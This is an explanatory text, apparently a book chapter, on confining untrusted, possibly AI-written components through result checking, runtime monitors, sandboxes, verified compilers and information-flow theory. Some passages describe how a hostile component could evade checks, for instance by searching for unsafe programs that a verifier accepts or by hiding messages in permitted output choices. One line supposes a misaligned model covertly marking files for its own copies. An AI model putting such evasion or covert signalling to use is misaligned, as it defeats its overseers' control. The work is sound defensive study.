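This avoids multiplying two matrices. The user multiplies B by r, then A by the result, then C by r. Each step takes about n² multiplications, while the schoolbook method for the full product takes n³.

Here is an example with a mistake in the bottom right corner of C, which should be 50:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
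```

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | pass |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | pass |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | fail |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | fail |

Two of the four possible columns expose the mistake. For larger matrices and other mistakes, at least half of the possible columns do. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has some nonzero entry d, say in column j. Once the other random digits in r are fixed, changing the j-th digit from 0 to 1 changes one entry of Dr by d, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. C therefore fails the test for at least half of all columns r.

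A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 trials take at most 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the school method.

This bound holds for every wrong C, even one designed to be hard to catch, because the checker makes its random choices after C is fixed.

For that reason the component must not know r in advance. If it knows that r will be (1,1), it can add 1 to one entry of the correct product and subtract 1 from another in the same row. Changing the top row from 19 and 22 to 20 and 21, for example, leaves Cr at (41,93). Using 20 fixed columns wouldn't help when n is 10,000, because each row would only have to satisfy 20 equations in 10,000 unknowns, and many wrong rows always do. The user should draw fresh random digits after receiving C, from a source that the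 component cannot predict or read.

The arithmetic also has to be exact. With rounded numbers, as in most machine learning, A(Br) and Cr will differ slightly even if the component computed C properly. The user then has to allow some tolerance, and a hostile component can hide errors within it.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions a user can do better than detect errors. They can correct them by asking the same faulty program different questions. Suppose a program P is supposed to compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing 7x by 101), and its author has made it give a wrong answer when x = 5. The user who wants f(5) picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and computes

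P(5 + r) − P(r)   modulo 101

If r is 60, the program receives 65 and 60 and returns 51 and 16. The difference is 35, which is the right answer, and the program never received the input 5.

Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The user repeats this 11 times with new values of r and takes the majority answer, which has less than a one in 30 million chance of being wrong.

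This makes a trigger's rarity a disadvantage to its author, because the rarer the fault, the less likely a randomly chosen question is to hit it. Random testing now only has to show that P is right on most inputs, which it does well.

If the program can remember earlier calls, it can subtract 60 from 65 and recover the 5, so the user should run each call in a fresh copy with no access to the others. The method also needs a function with a suitable algebraic property, here f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and the compressor has no such property. Mixing a file with random noise would hide the file from compress, but it would also destroy the patterns that make compression possible.

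### When the answer is itself a program

Translation validation checks, after each run of a compiler or optimiser, that the program it produced behaves like the one it was given. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers the compiler once and for all. With translation validation, the optimiser can use any method, including random changes or an AI model, provided that a checker can compare the two programs on every input.

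*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to speed up the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. CryptOpt starts with a correct machine-code program and repeatedly makes random changes, such as swapping the order of two operations or replacing an instruction. It times each version on the actual processor and keeps any that is no slower. The researchers did not try to prove anything about this search.

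They proved the checker correct instead. The checker runs the original and the optimised program on symbols rather than numbers, so a register might hold the expression x + y. It then rewrites the expressions into a standard form and checks whether they match. If they do, the programs give the same output on all inputs. This is feasible because such arithmetic code has no complicated branching. On ten kinds of processor, the accepted code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from the Clang compiler. CryptOpt also beat a hand-optimised Bitcoin library by 4%, but the researchers couldn't verify that version because they had no matching reference program.

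Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum contains machine-optimised code accepted in a similar way, although people had to write more of the proofs. Engineers first prove a simple version of a routine correct, then rework it with SLOTHY, a tool that searches for the fastest order of instructions, and other optimisers. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) proved for 15 pairs of routines that the fast version gives the same results as the simple one, in 19,000 lines of proof. They verified one optimisation at a time and chained the results together. Throughput rose by up to 38% for basic arithmetic operations and up to 23% for the curve operations built from them.

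*Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports a larger gain for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. Amazon's new code, part of which SLOTHY optimised, runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on the company's Graviton processors and is still proved correct. According to Amazon Science's *Better-performing “25519” elliptic-curve cryptography*, engineers cannot commit a change to s2n-bignum's code unless it passes its proof.

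Mazzucato and colleagues define "the same results" by choosing which parts of the machine's state must match when a routine ends. They let leftover working memory differ, since the caller shouldn't use it. That is sensible for speed, but an optimiser could then delete the instruction that wipes a secret key from working memory and still pass the comparison. Timing needs a separate proof, because two programs can return equal results at different speeds.

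Hardware designers can use the same approach. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication to save area and power. Before the change went into the design of an upcoming AI chip, it had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. The benefit was modest because other tools later in the design process also found this saving, but designers could use the change without trusting AlphaEvolve's reasoning.

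Sometimes only the evolved program's output matters, and the user can ignore the program itself. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that ran for about five hours to find a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. A separate program then recalculated the bound in exact fractions, rounding every logarithm in the direction that could only weaken the claim. This check didn't require anyone to understand the optimiser. Other work has since improved on the bound.

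### Learned controllers

A controller for a car or a drone is a harder case because its answers are actions, and an action that causes a crash can't be undone. There may also be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one, but it may be possible to tell whether the vehicle will still be able to avoid a crash after carrying it out.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is built on this. An untrusted controller normally drives. A simple fallback controller, which engineers can analyse fully, stands by. The safe envelope R is the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from then on. At regular intervals Δ, a monitor decides which controller is in charge. It leaves the untrusted one in control only if

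every situation reachable within time Δ, under any command, is in R

Because of the word "any", we don't need to know what the untrusted controller will do. Suppose the vehicle starts in R. If the condition holds, the vehicle is still in R at the next decision. If it doesn't, the fallback takes over while the vehicle is in R and, by the definition of R, keeps it safe. By induction, the vehicle is safe at all times.

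A car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the fallback before that point if it decides only every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next decision, the untrusted controller could cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which stopping takes 41.2 metres. The monitor must therefore switch unless the wall is at least about 43.2 metres away.

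Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested a design of this type in *SOTER* (2019) on a simulated surveillance drone. In 104 hours of flight, the untrusted software was in control more than 96% of the time, and the safe controllers took over 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times. In those cases the monitor had switched, but the operating system did not start the safe controller within the time the induction assumed. The researchers expected a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, to prevent this.

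Shielding applies the same reasoning to individual actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers write down a simplified model of the surroundings and a safety rule. An algorithm then finds the situations from which some strategy can obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the surroundings leads to another such situation, and otherwise substitutes an allowed action, which always exists. The learned controller can be a huge neural network because the analysis doesn't depend on the controller's internals, but the guarantee fails if the real surroundings do something that the model excludes.

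### Where checking answers fails

Some claims are hard to check. A user can easily confirm that a compressed file unpacks correctly or is less than half the size of the original, but confirming that it is the smallest possible file might require trying an astronomical number of shorter ones. Checking that two programs behave the same can be equally hard. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve speeds up code for computing on encrypted data, and a programmer has to review the best version before anyone uses it. An automatic equivalence check could reduce that work, but for this code it is still an unsolved research problem. CryptOpt's success on short pieces of arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that translation validation will work for AI-written code in general.

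A check is also of little use if the system can't do anything safe when an answer fails it. The compressor's fallback only uses extra disk space, and a user who rejects a matrix product can recompute it slowly. A car can fall back on braking, which works well on an empty road but poorly on a busy motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The component also influences how often the fallback runs, so a hostile one can cause rejections at the worst moment, such as when the disk is nearly full. The fallback therefore has to be acceptable even if the component's author chooses when to trigger it.

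Even unintentional failures use up the fallback's capacity. Philipp modified clingo, a solver for problems stated as logical rules, to produce certificates. Of the 15,693 runs that attempted a certificate, 31 produced no valid proof. That 0.2% failure rate is fine if someone can investigate the failures, but not if a system needs every answer within a millisecond.

If many answers would pass the check, the component chooses which one to return. Google uses a rule that AlphaEvolve discovered to decide which machine in a data centre runs which job, and Google DeepMind credits it with recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so every choice it makes is valid, but a hostile rule could still steer one customer's jobs to a particular machine. The compressor can likewise choose any file that unpacks to x, and could use that choice to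 hide a message.

Finally, the check covers only what the component returns. While compress is running, it might send x over the network or delete another file and still return a correct y.

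## Limiting what a component can reach

A sandbox prevents hidden side effects, such as deleting a file, by limiting the memory, files, devices and calls that a component can reach. Nobody has to specify the component's task, so the same sandbox works for a compressor, a spell checker or a program whose purpose is unknown.

Operating systems run each program as a process with its own memory, and the processor stops it from accessing the memory of other processes. But an ordinary process can usually open any file its user can open and connect to the internet, which is far more access than a compressor needs. Switching between processes also takes time, which adds up if a program calls a small component millions of times. Programmers have therefore looked for ways to isolate a component inside the process that uses it, here called the host.

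### Forcing every address into bounds

Software fault isolation limits what a component can reach by restricting its machine code. Wahbe and colleagues proposed it in 1993, according to *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation* (2018). The basic technique is address masking. Suppose the component may use only the memory addresses 7000 to 7999. Before each read or write, extra instructions keep the last three digits of the address and put a 7 in front. The address 7345 stays as it is, and 52,345 becomes 7345. Real systems do the same with binary digits. Masking makes bad addresses harmless to the host, but it doesn't detect them. A faulty component can still overwrite its own data.

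A hostile author might try to jump straight to the instruction that reads memory, skipping the one that masks the address. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for ARM processors, prevents this by reserving two registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, describe the rules. Register x21 holds the start of a region of 4 GiB, or 2³² bytes, and x18 holds the address to use. Apart from some special cases, such as the stack, the rules are:

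- No instruction may change x21.
- An instruction may change x18 only by setting it to x21 plus a 32-bit number.
- Every read or write must use the address in x18.

Since a 32-bit number is less than 2³², it follows that

x21 ≤ x18 < x21 + 2³²

This is true whichever instruction ran last, so the component's author gains nothing by making the code jump to a different instruction. An eight-byte read that starts at the last byte of the region would still run past the end. The host therefore leaves 4 GiB of addresses empty on each side of the region, and the processor stops the component if it touches them.

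A modified compiler produces code that follows these rules, but nobody has to trust the compiler. Before the code runs, a verifier scans the finished machine code and rejects it if any instruction isn't on a permitted list. Machine code that a hostile model writes directly has to pass the same scan.

Scanning is harder on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of one instruction can start a different one, much as "slaughter" contains "laughter", and a scan from the beginning would miss it. Google's Native Client, which let the Chrome browser run machine code from websites, dealt with this by restricting jumps. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules. If the code computes the target of a jump, it must first round the target down to a multiple of 32, for example from 1007 to 992. The verifier checks that an instruction starts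 at every multiple of 32, and that no multiple of 32 lies between the rounding and the jump. If the target is fixed in the code, it must be the start of an instruction that the verifier has seen, and it can't be a jump that relies on rounding, because the rounding would be skipped. Together, these rules ensure that the component can run only instructions that the verifier has checked.

### What the boundary guarantees

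Let M be the memory that the host gives the component, and K the set of calls that the host lets it make. The sandbox's guarantee covers every piece of code c that the verifier accepts:

```
at every step of every run,
    c reads and writes only inside M, and
    c runs code outside its own only by a call in K or by returning
```

Whatever its code does, the component's only effects are therefore what it leaves in M, what it returns, and what the calls in K do for it. The proof is by induction on the instructions executed. If the registers obey the rules before a permitted instruction, then the instruction accesses nothing outside M, and afterwards either the registers still obey the rules or the component has stopped.

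In refinement terms, the sandbox is a single, very weak specification that all accepted code meets. It does not restrict which bytes the component writes into M or which arguments it passes to the calls. It covers only reads, writes and calls, so a component can still run forever, or leak information through its running time, without crossing the boundary.

### A compressor without imports

Google announced in May 2017 that it was phasing out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly (*The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead*, 2018). WebAssembly, or Wasm, is an instruction format for an imaginary processor, and a compiler or interpreter translates its instructions for the real one. Its designers built confinement into the format, as Bosamiya, Lim and Parno describe in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (2022). A Wasm module's linear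 memory is a row of bytes numbered from 0, and addresses are positions in that row, so the module cannot refer to the host's memory. Jumps can only go to marked places within the same function. The module also has to list every outside function it uses as an import, and the host decides what to supply.

The compressor could be a module of this form:

```
(module
  (memory (export "memory") 32)
  (func (export "compress")
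    (param $in i32)  (param $in_len i32)
    (param $out i32) (param $out_len i32)
    (result i32)
    ... ))
```

The module starts with 32 pages of memory, or 2 MiB, and the dots stand for code that nobody has read. The host copies x into an input buffer, passes the positions and sizes of the input and output buffers, and gets back the length of the compressed file.

The compressor would need the operating system's help to open a socket (a program's end of a network connection), delete a file or read the clock. Wasm has no instruction for requesting that help, and this module has no import that could request it. A reviewer can confirm this by checking that the module lists no such import.

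The compressor can still fill the output buffer with rubbish or report that the compressed file is three billion bytes long. If the host copies that many bytes, the host itself reads beyond the buffer. So the host has to compare the reported length with the size of the buffer before it copies anything, and then check that the file unpacks to x.

The sandbox also makes this check more useful, because it can rule out a decompressor that stops working after a certain date. As Bosamiya and colleagues note, Wasm gives the same results every time, except for some details of floating-point arithmetic. If decompress has no imports, avoids floating-point numbers and starts each call with fresh memory, its result depends only on y. A file that passes the check today will then unpack correctly next year, as long as the host keeps the same module, runs it correctly and gives it enough memory and time.

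Companies already rely on Wasm to isolate programs written by people who don't trust each other. Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) report in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* that Fastly and Cloudflare, which run customers' programs on servers around the world, use Wasm to put many customers' code in a single process. Mozilla uses Wasm to isolate parts of its Firefox browser that may contain bugs.

### Capabilities in a microkernel

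A microkernel such as seL4 applies the same principle to whole processes. It leaves most of an operating system's work, including networking, to ordinary processes, and uses capabilities to control what each one can reach. A capability is a token that stands for one object, such as a piece of memory or a channel to another process, and the right to use it in certain ways. The kernel keeps each process's capabilities in a table that the process can't write to directly, so the process can't forge one. It can make a system call that uses the capability in slot 3, for example, but the call fails if that slot is empty.

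The compressor would get one capability to read the memory that holds x, one to write to the output memory, and one to report that it has finished. It couldn't open a socket because it would have no channel to the process that runs the network. The correctness proof of seL4 covers the kernel code that looks up and checks capabilities.

A reviewer can read this table as easily as a list of imports, but also has to check which capabilities other processes could send the compressor, because one process can send a capability to another over a channel that allows it. Calls between processes are also slower than calls into a component that shares the host's process, which take little longer than ordinary function calls, according to Bosamiya and colleagues. The microkernel is therefore the better choice for larger components that do more work per call.

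### Proving the sandbox itself

If the verifier accepts one bad instruction, the boundary may be worthless. A contest run by Google exposed exploitable bugs in early versions of Native Client's verifier. Morrisett and colleagues replaced that verifier, about 600 statements of C, with RockSalt, whose core is about 80 lines of Coq (now called Rocq). They proved that any program RockSalt accepts reads and writes only its own data and leaves its own code only at permitted points. The proof did not cover floating-point instructions.

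The weak point in Wasm is the compiler that turns a module into machine code, because it inserts the checks on memory accesses and may later optimise them away. Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm to examine the machine code from one such compiler, Lucet. VeriWasm checks that memory accesses stay in the module's regions and that jumps, calls and returns go only to valid places. They proved in Coq that its analysis never accepts unsafe code, and the proof attempt exposed several checks they had forgotten. In their tests, VeriWasm accepted all 119 safe modules and caught all 11 known bugs they tried.

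Bosamiya and colleagues proved a limited form of correctness for their compiler, vWasm. One of its passes adds memory checks, and the code this pass produces never makes a forbidden access, however long it runs, even if the pass's input is malicious. The preceding pass, which does most of the translation, is neither proved nor trusted, so an AI model could rewrite it without weakening the sandbox.

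Every ARM instruction is 32 bits long, so Sotoudeh and Yedidia could run through all 2³² possible instructions, about 4.3 billion, and have a solver check each one that the LFI verifier permits. A person had to write only about 20 lines, stating what must remain true of the registers. Earlier versions of LFI had permitted instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways, but this check found no remaining bugs.

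| System | Cost | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| RockSalt | 0.24 seconds to check a C program of 200,000 lines (Google's checker took 0.90) | The hand-translated C version that runs in practice |
| VeriWasm | Median of 1.7 seconds to check a real module, and no extra running time | The disassembler, and the runtime that sets up memory and carries out calls |
| vWasm | About 0.2% more running time for the sandbox checks | The assembler, among others |
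| LFI verifier | About 20 hours on 160 processor cores, once | The runtime |

The 0.2% overhead for vWasm comes only from confinement. Programs compiled with vWasm run 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than those compiled with other Wasm compilers, mostly because the unproved part does little optimisation. Bosamiya and colleagues also built rWasm, which translates Wasm into the safe part of the Rust language and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety, so the user has to trust that whole compiler. Building rWasm took one person-month, compared with two person-years for vWasm, and three of the four faster systems they tested beat it by only 3% to 26% on average.

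All these proofs assume that the processor model is correct. uwplse's *SaltShaker*, a tool that compares descriptions of x86 instructions, later found seven bugs in RockSalt's model. Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a serious bug in Lucet because its own model confused signed and unsigned numbers. A hostile author can search for code that such an error lets through, so it is worth putting a second barrier, such as a separate process, around the first.

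### The verifier inside Linux

The Linux kernel probably provides the largest test of accepting untrusted code after an automatic check. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Code in the kernel can reach all of the computer's memory, so Linux first runs a verifier on each program.

Software fault isolation forces addresses into bounds, whereas the eBPF verifier tries to prove that they are already in bounds. It follows the possible paths through the program and records what each register might contain. In an example from the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, a program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet. The program must first test that the packet has at least 14 bytes, and the verifier allows the read only on the branch where the test succeeded. The verifier also rejects programs that might never finish and programs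 that call kernel functions not allowed for their program type.

This method inevitably rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes u bytes to the start of an 800-byte buffer and then up to 800 − u bytes right after them. The second write can't go past byte 800, but the verifier records only that each length is between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1600. Developers work around such limits by hand. Of the 72 workarounds in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), 27 broke up programs that were too large for the verifier. An AI model can easily keep rewriting a program until it passes, but a hostile model can use the same loop to look for an unsafe program that passes.

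The eBPF verifier has accepted unsafe programs. It had grown to more than 22,000 lines by version 6.11 of Linux, and researchers keep finding errors in it. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's arithmetic into logical formulas and checks them. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 versions of the kernel. *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports six critical errors, which a different tool found by running accepted programs and watching for misbehaviour. Sun and Su's *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (2024) reports further bugs, two of which could give an ordinary user higher privileges. These errors are hard to notice because a wrong acceptance usually causes no warning, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025). Kernel Dispatch's *Linux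 mainline* (2026), a daily digest of changes to Linux, lists a batch of fixes from September 2026 for several kinds of unsafe program that the verifier had accepted.

Formal proofs cover part of the verifier. Agni now runs in the kernel's automatic tests, according to the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024), and has shown the verifier's arithmetic to be sound up to version 7.1-rc1. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new routine for tracking multiplications, which Linux adopted in version 6.18. But nobody had examined the whole verifier with formal methods when *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) appeared, partly because the verifier changes so much with every release.

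Even the proved part of the Linux eBPF verifier caused trouble for over three years. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, trace the problem to an assumption in the earlier proofs. The verifier keeps several records of each register, and the soundness theorem, though true, applied only when at least one value fitted all of them. Suppose one record puts a value between 0 and 15, another shows that it is exactly 15, and the program branches on whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, treated the branch as possible and narrowed the range to 0–10, which contradicted the other record. When it detected the contradiction, it discarded its information about the value, and could then reject a safe program because of code that never runs. In one incident, valid networking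 programs failed to load after a restart, and a whole cluster of machines lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues added a fast test for contradictions, and Linux has adopted its central operation.

Users can also get more safe programs accepted by supplying a proof whenever the verifier gets stuck. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the kernel's checker for such proofs, including invalid rules and steps that it never checked. A forged proof could therefore get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, has a correctness proof and is 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the eBPF verifier to generate the correct conditions to prove.

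eBPF's record is good evidence that automatic acceptance is practical on a huge scale, but not that the verifier alone can stop a hostile author. Most Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. *SafeBPF* (2024) adds address masking to programs that the verifier has accepted, so an out-of-bounds access that the verifier missed still stays inside the sandbox.

### Harm through a permitted call

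Suppose the host gives the compressor one import, save(name, data), so that it can write its output to disk. The host carries out the call with its own permissions, so the compressor can overwrite any file the host can write to by passing that file's name. The sandbox has still worked as proven, since the compressor made only a permitted call.

Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988, after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory that held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one of them chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records, although the user had no permission to change them.

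Capabilities remove this confusion because the user has to hand over a capability for the output file instead of a name, and can't hand over one they don't have. The compressor's host can similarly open the output file itself and supply save(data), which writes only to that file. If the component has to choose among files, the host can check that the name refers to a file inside one folder.

A reviewer has to consider everything that the permitted calls can do, in any order and with any arguments. That is easy for save(data) but hopeless for a call that runs any command the component passes to it, because the component can then do almost anything the host can.

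The sandbox proofs do not show that the calls a component can make are safe. Bosamiya and colleagues explicitly exclude confused deputies, and Sotoudeh and Yedidia assume that LFI's runtime, which carries out the calls, is correct. According to its documentation, the eBPF verifier ensures that programs call kernel functions with valid arguments, but developers must consider whether each function is safe to offer.

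A component can call a function with valid arguments and still misuse the result. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug in programs that the eBPF verifier accepts. In one of them, a program calls a kernel function to fill a buffer, the function fills only part of it, and the program passes on the whole buffer, including leftover kernel data. The verifier permits each step. To ensure that the program passes on only the filled part, it would have to connect the function's result with the later use of the buffer.

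A component with no imports still returns bytes that other programs act on. If the compressed file is malformed, it might trigger a bug in an ordinary decompressor on another computer. The recipient should therefore treat the file as untrusted and run decompress in a sandbox too.

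## Hidden messages in permitted choices

Even a sandboxed compressor can usually choose among many valid compressed files for the same input, and anyone who knows how it makes those choices can read a message hidden in them. If the compressor keeps its memory between calls and handles files from several customers, it could encode part of one customer's file in the choices it makes for the next customer's. Both files would still unpack correctly, so neither the round-trip proof nor the check on each answer would detect the leak.

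### How a correct component can leak a secret

The problem already appears with a single bit. Let h be a secret bit and o the bit that an observer sees. The specification S allows either value of o, whatever h is. The implementation I always outputs the secret:

```
beh(S) = { (h=0, o=0), (h=0, o=1), (h=1, o=0), (h=1, o=1) }
beh(I) = { (h=0, o=0),                         (h=1, o=1) }
```

Every trace in beh(I) is also in beh(S), so I refines S. Anyone who sees the output of I knows the secret, h. Someone who reads only S might still conclude that o reveals nothing about h, because S allows both values of o for each value of h. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives nearly the same example, with a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit.

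Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, because they expect refinement to preserve whatever they have shown about a specification. In *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, Guttman traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Jeremy Jacob, who did not use the name. In the 1990s, John McLean first formally described security policies as requirements on sets of runs. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) dates the "troubled relationship" between refinement and secrecy to McLean's work. The problem was well known by the time Mantel (2001) wrote about it.

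*A probabilistic approach to information hiding* distinguishes two ways secrets can leak. An observer may be able to infer something about secret events from visible events that depend on them, or an insider may act as a "mole" and pass information in a code agreed beforehand. A mole needs choices that the specification leaves open, and a hostile author can make the component a mole.

### Which secrecy requirements survive refinement

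Because I refines S, every trace property that holds for S also holds for I. Only a requirement about several runs together can hold for S and fail for I.

Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. If T is the set of all traces a component can produce, the component satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P and a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Each set in H is one acceptable complete behaviour for a component.

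For a trace t, write pub(t) for the inputs that the observer may know, sec(t) for the secret inputs, and obs(t) for what the observer sees. Noninterference is then the hyperproperty

```
NI = { T : for all t and u in T,
           if pub(t) = pub(u) then obs(t) = obs(u) }
```

Noninterference (NI) requires that two runs differing only in their secrets look the same to anyone who can't see those secrets. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982. In their version, removing the secret users' commands must not change what other users see. Clarkson and Schneider call a closely related version observational determinism.

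NI rejects S, because the observer may see 0 in one run and 1 in another. That seems harsh if S describes a fair coin, which tells nobody anything about h. A looser requirement, generalised noninterference, accepts S:

```
GNI = { T : for all t and u in T, there is a v in T with
            sec(v) = sec(t),  pub(v) = pub(u),  obs(v) = obs(u) }
```

Whatever the observer sees must be possible for every value of the secret. S passes this test, but I fails it because, for example, it has no run in which the secret h is 0 and the observer sees 1.

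The difference between the two definitions explains the paradox. A hyperproperty H is closed under subsets if removing traces from an acceptable set always leaves an acceptable set. In that case, if beh(S) is in H and beh(I) ⊆ beh(S), then beh(I) is in H too. NI is closed under subsets because it constrains every pair of traces, and removing traces creates no new pairs. GNI isn't, because it requires certain traces to exist, and a refinement may remove them. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are closed under subsets.

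Refinement can fail to preserve mean response time as well as secrecy. Suppose a specification allows ten runs, nine with a response time of 0.5 seconds and one of 5 seconds, for a mean of 0.95 seconds. An implementation that always takes the slow path is a refinement, but its mean is 5 seconds.

Roscoe (1995) argued in *CSP and determinism in security modelling* that the best way to specify secrecy is to require the system to be deterministic from the observer's point of view. If the public inputs already fix what the observer sees, a refinement has no choice left that could encode a secret. Determinism has to be judged from the observer's point of view because a component that always outputs the secret h is deterministic for someone who knows h, but not for an observer who doesn't.

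Another option is to keep the specification's freedom and demand more of the refinement. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* requires that no refinement step give the observer knowledge that the abstract model did not already make available. This permits harmless randomness, but the component's author must prove a stronger relation than beh(I) ⊆ beh(S).

A user can ask for a machine-checked proof of noninterference, just as they can for the round trip. A standard method, self-composition, turns the question about two runs into a question about one run of a longer program. The longer program runs the original, then a copy with all its variables renamed. The proof must show that if both start with the same public inputs, they end with the same public outputs, whatever their secrets were. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to requirements that compare any fixed number of runs.

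For the compressor, such a proof would show that the file y depends only on x and not on what earlier calls left in memory. A sandbox can ensure this without a proof. If compress runs under the same restrictions as the sandboxed decompress, including fresh memory for each call, nothing from another customer's file can reach y. The compressor can still hide in y information about x or a message its author wrote into the code. Anyone who can unpack y gets x anyway, so hidden information about x does little harm. A message from the author could do more, for example if the author is a misaligned model that marks files so other copies of itself can recognise them.

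### How much a component can hide

Counting the choices gives an upper limit on the hidden message. If the contract allows N different outputs on a call, the output can carry at most

log₂ N bits

Suppose the component passes on one of M equally likely messages and the receiver guesses the message from the output. The receiver has one guess for each of the N permitted outputs, so the guesses cover at most N messages, and the chance of guessing right is at most N/M. The receiver can be certain of the message only if M ≤ N. Over several calls, the numbers of permitted outputs multiply, so the bits they can carry add up. This limit holds for any code the component and the receiver might have agreed on, but it doesn't cover information from other things the receiver can observe, such as running time.

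The run-length compressor shows where the choices come from. A run of 1,001 equal letters has 1,000 gaps between neighbouring letters, and at each gap the compressor may start a new pair or continue the old one. That makes 1,000 free two-way choices and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid files, so one file can carry

log₂ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes

This is enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. Practical formats allow similar choices. In zlib's format, for instance, a compressor can replace a repeated passage with a reference to any of several earlier copies, or write the passage out again.

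Most of these choices make the file longer, so a limit on its size also limits the message. If the contract allows at most two pairs for the run of 1,001 letters, only 1,001 files are possible, one with a single pair and 1,000 with two. The capacity falls from 1,000 bits to just under 10. But even a single bit per call adds up to 125,000 bytes over a million calls.

A user might hope to catch the component by looking for suspicious patterns in its choices. Research on encryption gives little reason for optimism.

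### Encryption code that gives away its key

An encryption component needs the secret key on every call, so a sandbox can't withhold it. Its output also goes where strangers can read it. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014), written in response to reports of mass surveillance, examines what happens if an attacker replaces the encryption program with a subverted one. The paper calls this an algorithm-substitution attack.

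The subverted program contains an extra key that only the attacker knows. The attack succeeds if the encrypted messages reveal their contents to the attacker and users cannot distinguish them from the output of the genuine program. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption* (Carnemolla and Di Raimondo, 2024) explains that the formal definitions therefore measure both how well users can detect the substitution and how well the attacker can gather information.

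Many encryption schemes mix a fresh random number into each message, so each text has a huge number of valid encryptions. A subverted program can leak the user's key through its choice among them, using a second key held by the attacker to make the choices look random to everyone else. Bellare and colleagues showed that such attacks work against a large class of common schemes. Leaking a 128-bit key at one bit per message takes at least 128 messages, which a busy server sends in far less than a second.

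Encryption schemes that use a counter instead of a random number can resist this kind of subversion. Suppose exactly one encrypted message decrypts correctly for a given key, text and counter value. If the genuine program must be able to decrypt the subverted program's messages, the subverted program has to produce that one. Its output is then identical to the genuine program's and carries log₂ 1 = 0 hidden bits. Roscoe's point about determinism also applies here.

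In *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015), Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering objected to the assumption that subverted messages always decrypt correctly. If the program may fail on even a very rare input, an attacker who can get that input encrypted can use the failure to extract the key, and users are very unlikely to notice. Under this slightly weaker assumption, no scheme, even a deterministic one, is safe by the 2014 definition.

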